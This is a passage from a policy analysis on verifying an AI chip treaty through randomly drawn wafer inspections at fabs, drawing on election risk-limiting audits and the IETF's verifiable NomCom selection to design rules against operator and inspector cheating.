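Inspectors can enter a neighbouring building only if the treaty allows it. The two linked SMIC fabs described earlier show how a boundary can run through a production line. Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) explain in *Fab Whack-A-Mole* that one building works on advanced chips and is on the US Entity List, a register of organisations that need a licence to buy American technology. The other can import advanced machines because it officially runs only older processes. Patel and colleagues argue from the layout that the track between the buildings lets the restricted line use the other building's machines, but the layout does not prove that this happens.

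A chip treaty with the same kind of boundary would give the operator a lawful way to avoid inspection. In a fab spread over two buildings, a lot might cross the bridge between them many times during production. If the inspectors' mandate ended at the bridge, the operator could answer any inconvenient request by saying, often truthfully, that the wafer had just crossed.

The remedy is to define the site by where wafers can go. Any building that a carrier can reach by track is part of the site, whoever owns it, and the wafer list, the freeze and the inspectors' right of access all cover it. An operator could respond by taking down the bridge and using a van. Patel and colleagues describe a startup, free to import nearly all advanced Western equipment, that is building its cleanroom across the street from a chipmaker on the Entity List, and they conclude that it is trivial to set up an unrestricted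 company next door to a restricted one. But a van, unlike an enclosed bridge, has to take wafers through a guarded exit, where the holding time applies to them.

### Five rules and how operators might abuse them

No fab has tried the rules that follow. They combine the arithmetic above with the practice of auditors.

**The operator declares out-of-reach wafers before the draw.** When it commits to the wafer list at 06:20, it marks each such wafer and gives the reason, the machine and the time when the wafer will be available. This takes little work, since the factory software already records which lots are in which machines. An operator could mark its violating wafers to gain time, but that would make them easier to find. If all 100 violating wafers are among 500 marked ones, inspectors who draw 14 extra wafers from the marked group have about a 96% chance of getting at least one. Financial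 auditors similarly put riskier items in their own group and sample it separately.

A machine may also fail after 06:20. The operator should have to report the failure at once, whether or not the inspectors have asked for any of the wafers inside. Otherwise the operator could wait to see which wafers the inspectors wanted and then claim a fault.

**Inspectors never accept a substitute.** They may enlarge the sample by continuing down the ranking, but the refused wafer stays on the list of wafers owed. The rule applies to the inspectorate as well as the operator, because a bribed inspector could otherwise accept a doubtful excuse and take an easier wafer. The drawback is that the inspection can't always finish the same day, and the laboratory may receive the sample in several shipments.

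**The operator delivers each wafer within a fixed time, under seal and camera.** The deadline would depend on why the wafer can't be reached, for example two hours if it is in an ordinary machine, a day if it is in a furnace and five days if a machine has broken down. Until delivery, inspectors keep a camera on the machine and a seal on its doors, because the operator could otherwise use the delay to swap in a decoy. The operator could instead ruin the evidence, perhaps by overheating the furnace until the wafer's pattern is unreadable, so an unreadable wafer has to count as undelivered. Two inspectors might have to stay overnight. The fab would lose little time, because the inspectors would want only about four wafers from each furnace load of 125.

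**The treaty caps the number of out-of-reach wafers.** A cap of 5% leaves room for four full furnaces, but it doesn't protect the inspection by itself, because 100 violating wafers fit easily among 500. Its main use is to stop an operator from marking half the fab and dragging out the deliveries for weeks. A second and much lower cap has to apply to wafers that the operator never delivers. Suppose it uses the whole allowance for violating wafers:

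| Wafers the operator may withhold for good | Chance of catching the violation |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 94% |
| 20 | about 91% |
| 50 | about 78% |
| 100 | 0% |

A power cut could push an honest fab over either cap. The inspectors should then collect the same wafers when the machines reopen, because a new draw would give the operator another chance at a favorable selection.

A wafer that the operator never delivers counts as a finding against the operator. Without this rule, an operator would always choose to lose a wafer that would expose its secret. Operators will resist this rule more than any other, because it can penalise an honest accident.

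### Scoring a missing item as the worst case

Election auditors have a similar rule, backed by a mathematical proof. *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies* (Bañuelos and Stark, 2012) considers audits that test an announced result by examining randomly drawn ballots. The auditors find each ballot through a manifest, which may wrongly send them to, for example, the 142nd ballot in a box that holds only 140. The paper proposes that the auditors then pretend they found a ballot showing whatever would most weaken the case for the announced winner. In one common kind of audit, the imaginary ballot is a vote for every loser.

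To see why this is safe, suppose the manifest has the right total, but one box holds two fewer ballots than listed. Other boxes must then hold two more than listed, and the auditors can never draw those two because no number leads to them. If the two surplus ballots were moved into the gaps in the short box, every real ballot would have the same chance of selection, as in a perfect audit. Nobody knows how those two ballots are marked, but neither can be worse for the announced winner than the imaginary ballot that fills the gap in the actual audit. An audit that uses the imaginary ballots is therefore at least as strict a test of the announced result as a perfect audit.

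The auditors have to do this only for the missing ballots they draw, which surprised Bañuelos and Stark. They need an upper limit on the total number of ballots, but not the number missing. If the manifest lists 22,371 ballots and there can't be more than 24,000, they draw numbers from 1 to 24,000 and treat anything above 22,371 as a missing ballot. The rule adds no work for officials who keep an accurate manifest.

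If enough ballots are missing to change the outcome, Bañuelos and Stark suggest a careful investigation and a full manual check of the manifest. If the manifest lists more ballots than voters cast, they take this as evidence of ballot-box stuffing or another serious problem, and look for fraud instead of adjusting the statistics.

*MERGE* (2024), a design for in-person voting at remote locations, applies the same rule to paper ballots delayed or lost in the post. This is close to the fab's problem, since the missing ballot may well exist somewhere else.

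Inspectors could use the idea to check the length of the wafer list. Suppose records of blank wafers bought and finished wafers shipped allow for up to 10,200 wafers on site, but the operator has listed 10,000. Inspectors could draw from the numbers 1 to 10,200 and treat any number above 10,000 as a wafer that cannot be reached. About six of the 300 draws would be above 10,000, and the operator would have to explain the 200-wafer difference.

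In an election audit, however, a missing ballot means some extra counting, and at worst a full hand count. In a fab, the worst case is that the missing wafer was full of forbidden accelerators, so scoring it that way amounts to accusing a state of breaking the treaty. An honest operator that had lost track of ten wafers out of 10,000 would face about a 26% chance that at least one of them is drawn on a given visit. If it had ten such losses at each of six visits in a year, it would face about an 84% chance of at least one accusation.

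An undelivered wafer should therefore begin as an open finding and trigger a fuller examination, the fab's equivalent of a full hand count. Inspectors would examine the rest of the missing wafer's lot and every wafer the operator had marked out of reach. In the running example, that is 500 wafers, worth $10 million at the earlier price, so inspectors would want to check most of them on site. If the operator cannot produce these either, the finding becomes a violation. An operator trying to protect one violating wafer would then have to lose all its neighbours as well.

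Election audits can already end in a result that is neither a pass nor a fail. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) presents a method for auditing with inaccurate ballot lists, in which the audit ends as "Inconclusive" if the preliminary checks on the list fail. Drawing an unlabeled ballot also counts against the audit, which can stop an honest audit from succeeding but can't help a wrong result pass.

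### Do refusals follow the draw?

The seed takes no account of whether a wafer is out of reach. If the operator marked 5% of its wafers at 06:20, about 5% of the sample should be marked too, or 15 wafers out of 300. Chance will move the number up or down a little. The usual measure of that spread, the standard deviation, is

√(300 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 3.8

If inspectors draw 300 wafers, it would be unremarkable for 8 to 22 of them to be out of reach. If 45 were out of reach, that would be 30 more than expected, or about eight standard deviations. Chance alone would produce that less than once in ten billion visits. Out-of-reach wafers sit together in furnaces and carriers, but this doesn't affect the calculation because the inspectors draw wafers one at a time.

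The right conclusion depends on when the operator marked the 45 wafers. If all of them were on the 06:20 list, someone probably knew the draw before it happened, and the inspectorate should look for a leak of its secret number. If only 15 were on the list, the operator refused the other 30 after hearing the requests. Inspectors can object to those refusals without statistics, because the treaty would already require an explanation for each one.

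A careful operator would pass this test on a single visit by refusing only the three or so violating wafers in the sample. That would raise the total from 15 refusals to 18, and about one honest visit in four would have 18 or more. If the operator did this at every visit, there would be about 180 refusals after ten visits against an expected 150, an excess of two and a half standard deviations. After thirty visits, or five years at six a year, the excess would be more than four standard deviations. The test can check an operator's long-term record, but it can't replace the delivery of each drawn wafer.

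Inspectors can also look for features that the refused wafers share. The Financial Reporting Council asks auditors to consider whether errors have a type, place or period in common, and warns that such errors may be deliberate. Suppose one product accounts for 10% of a fab's wafers but nine of the fab's 15 refusals. If the refusals were independent, the chance of that would be about three in a million. But a single furnace load could easily consist of one product, so the refusals may not be independent, and inspectors should check the machines before accusing anyone.

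A lot that is repeatedly unreachable is harder to explain than one that is unreachable once. A furnace run lasts hours, so a lot listed as "in furnace" at midnight every night for a week is either in a broken machine or not in a furnace.

### What operators could fairly object to

Honest staff can fetch the wrong item. The Colorado Secretary of State requires at least two audit board members from different parties to fetch each drawn ballot, or to watch county staff fetch it, and to check the seals on the containers against the logs. Even so, the Colorado Department of State's *2025 Coordinated Election Risk-limiting Audit Discrepancy Report* lists fetching the wrong ballot among the five likely causes of that year's discrepancies. State officials inferred these causes afterwards from images of the ballots.

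If operators could fail to deliver one drawn wafer per visit without consequences, the chance of detecting an operator with 100 violating wafers would fall from 95% to about 81%. The operator would escape whenever the draw included none of the violating wafers or only one. With two allowed failures, the chance would fall to about 58%. To allow one failure and still have a 95% chance of detection, inspectors would need to draw roughly 470 wafers instead of 300.

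Accepting other evidence is less burdensome. When a customer doesn't reply to an auditor's question about a debt, the auditor can check whether the customer later paid it. Similarly, if a robot arm drops a drawn wafer, inspectors could accept the fragments together with a recording of the accident from their own camera. The operator's log alone should not be enough, because the operator writes it.

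Trade secrets are a second concern. The marks on the wafer list would show which machines were busy and for how long, and a competitor could use that to estimate capacity. With a separate salt for each field, the operator could show inspectors a yes or no for every wafer and reveal the reasons only for sampled wafers. Customers may still dislike having inspectors at the door of a restricted bay. Baker notes that states accepted inspectors close to sensitive information in nuclear arms control. He also thought in 2023 that states would probably accept a smaller burden from verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, at least while they gave AI security a low priority.

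An operator may also fear that a hostile inspectorate would invent findings, for instance by arriving after the deadline and recording the wafer as undelivered. Both sides should therefore sign a record of when the operator offers each wafer. If the inspectors are late, the wafer should stay under both sides' seals until they collect it. A late arrival shouldn't cancel the request, because a single bribed inspector could then excuse the three violating wafers by missing the appointment.

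## Checking the draw afterwards

Most states in a chip treaty will have nobody in the fab when inspectors draw wafers. If these states receive a complete record of the visit, they can still repeat the calculation that used the seed to select 300 wafers and compare the result with the wafers the inspectors took.

### The record

Each treaty party would need:

- the operator's list commitment (the top hash and the number of entries) and the time it arrived
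- the statement *S*, in which the inspectorate fixed the method before the visit
- the beacon's value *R*, with its signature
- the inspectorate's secret *K* and the hash that committed to it, or, if several parties contributed numbers to the seed, every commitment and every opened number
- the selection program
- the position of every drawn wafer, with its opened entry and the codes that tie the entry to the top hash
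- the outcome for every drawn wafer, including late deliveries and refusals, with the operator's reasons

The codes for 300 entries from a list of 10,000 take up about 135 kilobytes, less than one good photograph of a wafer.

The arrival time of the top hash is the easiest item to fake, because an inspectorate helping the operator could backdate it. The operator should therefore send the hash to every party at 06:20, so that each can record when it arrives. If twenty parties received it before the 06:30 pulse, nobody can have changed the list to suit that pulse.

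### Repeating the calculation

An official in a distant capital could then go through the following checks.

1. Compare the arrival time of the top hash with the time of the beacon pulse. If the hash came second, the list was late and the operator could have rearranged it.
2. Compare *S* and the program with the copies that the inspectorate sent out weeks earlier. A difference means that someone changed the rules, perhaps to draw fewer wafers.
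3. Check the beacon's signature, and check that the pulse is the one *S* calls for. This exposes a swapped public value.
4. Hash *K* and compare the result with the commitment. This exposes a swapped secret.
5. Compute the seed, run the program and compare the 300 positions with those in the inspectors' report. A missing position means that someone dropped a wafer, and an extra one means that someone added a wafer.
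6. Follow the codes from each opened entry to the top hash. If they lead to a different hash, the operator changed the entry after committing to it.
7. Confirm that all 300 positions have an outcome, since an inspector could report a position and leave out the refusal.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, has long used draws that outsiders can repeat. Every year it picks ten volunteers at random for the committee that nominates its leaders. According to *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (Eastlake, 2004), members of the clergy drew names on pieces of paper for the first three years, and the chair's spouse drew them in the fourth. The IETF then switched to an algorithm.

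Under Eastlake's method, the chair publishes a numbered list of volunteers, the exact algorithm and the future events that will supply the random numbers, preferably public lotteries. His made-up example has 25 volunteers. Anyone can join the lottery and horse-racing results into one line of text, hash it and read the hash as a very large number. Dividing that number by 25 leaves a remainder of 16, and adding one gives volunteer 17. Dividing a second hash by 24, the number of volunteers left, gives the next name in the same way. According to the IETF's *NomCom 2026-2027 Volunteer Selection Process* (2026), the chair still used this method in July 2026, with lotteries in New Zealand, the United States, Europe and Western Australia.

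The method exposed an honest mistake in 2022. After welcoming people to the committee, the chair, Rich Salz, withdrew his announcement because "nobody can repeat my results" (IETF, *NomCom selection is wrong*, 2022). Later that day, he explained in *Corrected announcement of NomCom members* (2022) that he had run the algorithm on a different list from the one he had posted. He reran it on the posted list, and several people confirmed the result. Anyone can repeat the selection by pasting the names and numbers into a public web page, the *IETF NOMCOM Selection Calculator*.

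Small differences in format can spoil the comparison. In 2006 the chair took his random numbers from the trading volumes of twelve companies, which the newspaper printed in hundreds of shares and he rounded to thousands. Lange (2006) lists Steinway at 225 hundred shares, or 22.5 thousand, which the chair rounded up to 23. Many computer programs round halves to the nearest even number, so someone using one to check the draw could have entered 22 and got a completely different committee. For a fab, the inspectorate has to fix the format of every input in *S*, including leading zeros.

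Rules that officials apply after the draw also cause problems. The IETF allows no more than two committee members from the same employer. In 2019, the chair misapplied that rule and had to issue the IETF's *Updated Nomcom 2019-2020* (2019). In 2020, correcting one volunteer's employer changed the result, as the IETF's *Second Updated Nomcom 2020-2021* (2020) records. A treaty might similarly limit the number of wafers taken from one customer. The committed list would then have to include the customer's name, so that nobody could revise the name once the draw was known.

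US state audits offer outsiders a similar check. Because Colorado's counties commit to their ballot lists before the dice roll, anyone with the seed and a ballot list can work out which ballots staff should have fetched. If Cuyahoga County had been required to publish a seed for its 2004 recount, staff who picked matching ballots in advance would have had to explain why those weren't the ballots the seed selected.

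These draws show that strangers can repeat a published calculation and will notice when the result differs, but none of the draws had to withstand a hostile state.

### What can stay secret

The IETF publishes its whole list, but a fab's list is a trade secret. The hash tree and separate salts let the operator open only the 300 drawn entries. The operator can show states outside the inspection only each drawn entry's position and whatever identifier the selection uses.

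If every state could read the product field, competitors could estimate each product's share of the fab's wafers. A product with a 10% share will account for about 30 of the 300 wafers drawn, give or take ten, so a competitor could estimate that share to within about 3.5 percentage points after one visit and about 1.4 after six.

Even a sealed list reveals the number of wafers on site, because it has one entry per wafer. A competitor who sees 55,000 entries and knows that a wafer spends 12 weeks in the fab can work out that the plant makes about 20,000 wafers a month. Adding blank entries would barely help, since the share of blanks among the drawn positions would show how much padding there was.

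Wafer identifiers also reveal how much a fab produces if it numbers its lots in sequence. If the highest lot number in the sample rises from 41,200 to 42,800 between visits two months apart, the plant has started about 1,600 lots, or 40,000 wafers, in that time. If the seed selects wafers by their position on a list, the operator can show the laser marks only to the inspectors, and the other parties can refer to each wafer by its list number.

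Checking the drawn entries gives the parties no direct information about the other 9,700. A small independent team, preferably from states without a chip industry, could examine those on the operator's premises. The team would first check that the full list produces the top hash, because the operator could otherwise show them an altered list. They would then look for duplicate identifiers, check that the product totals match the declaration, and compare the list with the one from midnight. They would leave with only a yes or no for each question and no copy of the data. The other states would have to trust the team, and the operator would have to accept that its members might remember some of what they saw.

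### What the calculation cannot catch

Recomputing a draw doesn't show whether the list it used was complete. Three days after correcting the 2022 result, Salz (2022) reported in *Registration/volunteer gap* that the IETF's staff had uploaded one batch of volunteers on 8 July, but the final list didn't appear until 25 July. Of the 51 people who registered in between, 28 had never had their eligibility checked, and about seven would have qualified. Everyone who repeated the draw from the final list of 265 names got the right ten people, but those seven had no chance of selection. In a fab, only checking wafers against records in the cleanroom can expose the same gap.

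The calculation also can't show that the operator handed over the wafer that the seed picked. A distant state sees two signatures and a seal number, which prove little if the inspector and the operator are working together. An observer from a third state would help. The inspectors could also publish a hash of each wafer's photograph as soon as they take it. The laboratory would photograph the wafer again on arrival, and a reviewer with access to both photographs could compare them.

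Discarded draws are harder to detect, because the record of a twentieth draw looks the same as the record of a first. The treaty should therefore require the inspectorate to announce and number every draw. At the start of each year, the inspectorate would publish a numbered series of commitments, each to a different secret, and each draw could use only the secret with the same number. A draw would begin when every party had received the operator's top hash and the draw number. It would have to end in a published record, even if a fire or other emergency stopped the visit.

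Suppose the inspectorate and the operator ran a private draw at 06:30 and announced it only if they liked the result. The other parties would receive the announcement after the pulse, so the first check would expose the private draw. If the inspectorate and the operator announced the draw before the pulse, they would have to accept the result, because everyone would notice a missing number.

### What many draws can reveal

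Over time, the parties can also test whether the inspectorate favours particular wafers. Suppose a product line makes up 10% of a fab's wafers, but 20 of 100 drawn wafers belong to it. The expected number is 10, and the standard deviation is

√(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3

Twenty hits is therefore about 3.3 standard deviations too many, which would happen by chance about once in 500 times.

A result that honest draws would produce once in 500 tests is weaker evidence of tampering than it sounds, because a treaty body that tests ten product lines at each of 50 fabs should expect one such result by chance. The parties should either name the tests in advance or treat a surprising result as a reason to test the next year's draws.

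Small biases take far longer to detect. The table gives the time until the expected excess reaches 3.3 standard deviations, assuming an honest share of 10%, 300 wafers per visit and six visits a year.

| Share of the sample after rigging | Extra wafers per visit | Draws needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30 | 100 | One visit |
| 12% | 6 | 2,500 | About a year and a half |
| 11% | 3 | 10,000 | Between five and six years |
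| 10.5% | 1 or 2 | 40,000 | About 22 years |

A state that wants to study a rival's design needs only one wafer, so an inspectorate helping that state could stay on the bottom row indefinitely. Rare products are easier to protect. If only ten of the 10,000 wafers carry a new design, an honest draw includes at least one of them about 26% of the time, and the chance of that on six visits in a row is about one in 3,000.

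When an inspectorate steers the draw away from an ally's violating wafers, the other parties cannot detect it at the time because they do not know which wafers those are. If a former employee reveals years later which lots were violating, the parties can check the old draws. The chance that six honest draws would all miss 100 violating wafers is about one in 90 million. This check requires the operator to keep its full lists for years. The treaty should punish a failure to open an old list as severely as a violating wafer, because otherwise the operator could avoid the check by losing the file.

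Operators may also rig refusals. The parties can test for that by checking whether refused wafers cluster, as described in the previous section.

### When someone disputes a draw

The IETF's worst dispute over a draw was in 2006. Andrew Lange, that year's chair, published the list of 69 volunteers late, and it included a sitting member of an IETF board, who wasn't eligible. The draw hadn't picked that person, but Lange decided to remove the name and draw again with new random numbers, in a message reproduced by Farber (2006), in *more on Now there seems to be lack of communicaiton here*. Only two of the original ten were on the new committee Lange announced.

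A participant wrote in *Adjusting the Nomcom process* (2006) that neither mistake alone was fatal. Together, they meant that someone could have changed the result by adding the name after seeing the random numbers. A cheat who could add or leave out each of 20 ineligible names could choose from over a million versions of the list.

Brian Carpenter, who had advised Lange, thought that a reset was the only way to be sure of an unbiased selection. Klensin (2006) disagreed in *Now there seems to be lack of communicaiton here*. He argued that a second sample is unbiased if people decide to draw it before anyone knows the first, but that the process is biased once someone has seen the first sample and is free to reject it, however good the reason. Leslie (2006) added in *NomCom 2006/07* that a restart was no more random than skipping the ineligible name and would make people suspect that someone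 had disliked the first committee. A blogger warned in *ietf nomcom fiasco* (2006) that the reset created a precedent for redoing draws until they gave the desired result.

The blogger proposed giving each volunteer a score computed from the seed and that person's email address, much like Rivest's ticket numbers. A person left off the list by mistake could then still get a score. In a fab, an operator that knew the seed could abuse this by giving an omitted wafer an identifier whose score would keep it from being selected.

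Eastlake's method already handled this more simply by keeping the numbering, skipping anyone ineligible and continuing down the order. Chairs have since replaced people who drop out in the same way. The IETF's *Nomcom 2015* (2015) records the chair's announcement that he would use the same seeds and take the eleventh name. In 2022, one selected member stopped replying to messages. *Next steps after objection resolution* (Salz, 2022) describes going down the order to the fourteenth name, because two people had declined and another would have been the third from the same company. Someone appealed, arguing that the rules required a new selection. The IETF's *NomCom 2022-2023 Final Report* records that the appeal failed and that the chair's team reported that the rule was unclear.

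Inspectors could skip a wafer only if its entry should never have been on the list, since an operator, unlike a volunteer, can't decline.

Corrections to the list also need a deadline, which must fall before the random numbers exist. Otherwise, as Rescorla points out in *On 3797 alternatives*, ten allied volunteers who knew the numbers could each stay or withdraw, giving them 1,024 committees to choose from. In July 2025, after complaints about timing, the IETF's NomCom chair moved all the lottery draws to dates after the period for contesting the list (*NomCom 2025-2026 Volunteer Selection Process*, 2025).

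A fab treaty could build Klensin's distinction into its timetable. Any party can check the arrival time of the top hash, the statement and the beacon's signature without knowing *K*. These checks take a computer seconds, so the parties can finish them between the 06:30 pulse and the first request at 07:00. If headquarters sends *K* to the team only at 07:00, nobody in the fab knows the selection until the complaint period ends. A valid complaint in that half hour would cancel the draw, and the inspectors would start again with the next numbered secret. An operator that deliberately spoiled its own draw would gain nothing and would prolong the freeze.

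After 07:00 the draw would stand. If someone later found an arithmetic mistake, the inputs would still determine the right 300 wafers, as they determined the right ten people in 2022, and inspectors would collect any of these they had missed. By then the operator would have known for hours which wafers those were and might have swapped them, so the inspectors should compute the draw with two independently written programs before they request any wafers.

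Some faults can't be corrected from the record, the most serious being a *K* that doesn't match its commitment. The remedy should be to make a second draw and examine both samples, with a violating wafer in either counting against the operator. If the first sample were discarded, a corrupt inspector could rescue the operator by spoiling a draw that had caught it. Having to deliver both samples also cuts the operator's chance of escape in the running example from 5% to about 0.2%. If the operator fears that someone steered the first draw towards a customer's design, a machine that shows only a green or a red light could examine the wafers from that draw on site.

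A second draw helps a state that wants a particular wafer. The inspectorate should therefore have no right to request a second draw, and each of the other parties should be allowed only a small number each year.

The treaty also needs a way to end disputes. The IETF's rules give members at least a week to challenge a result and the chair 48 hours to respond. Eastlake's (2023) draft update of his method, *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection*, would go further by automatically rejecting a late challenge from someone missing from the list, even if the delay wasn't that person's fault. A fab treaty could allow a week for checking the calculation and keep the laboratory's results sealed until then, so that no state could see what the wafers contained before deciding whether to object. If the reviewers couldn't agree, the draw would stand.
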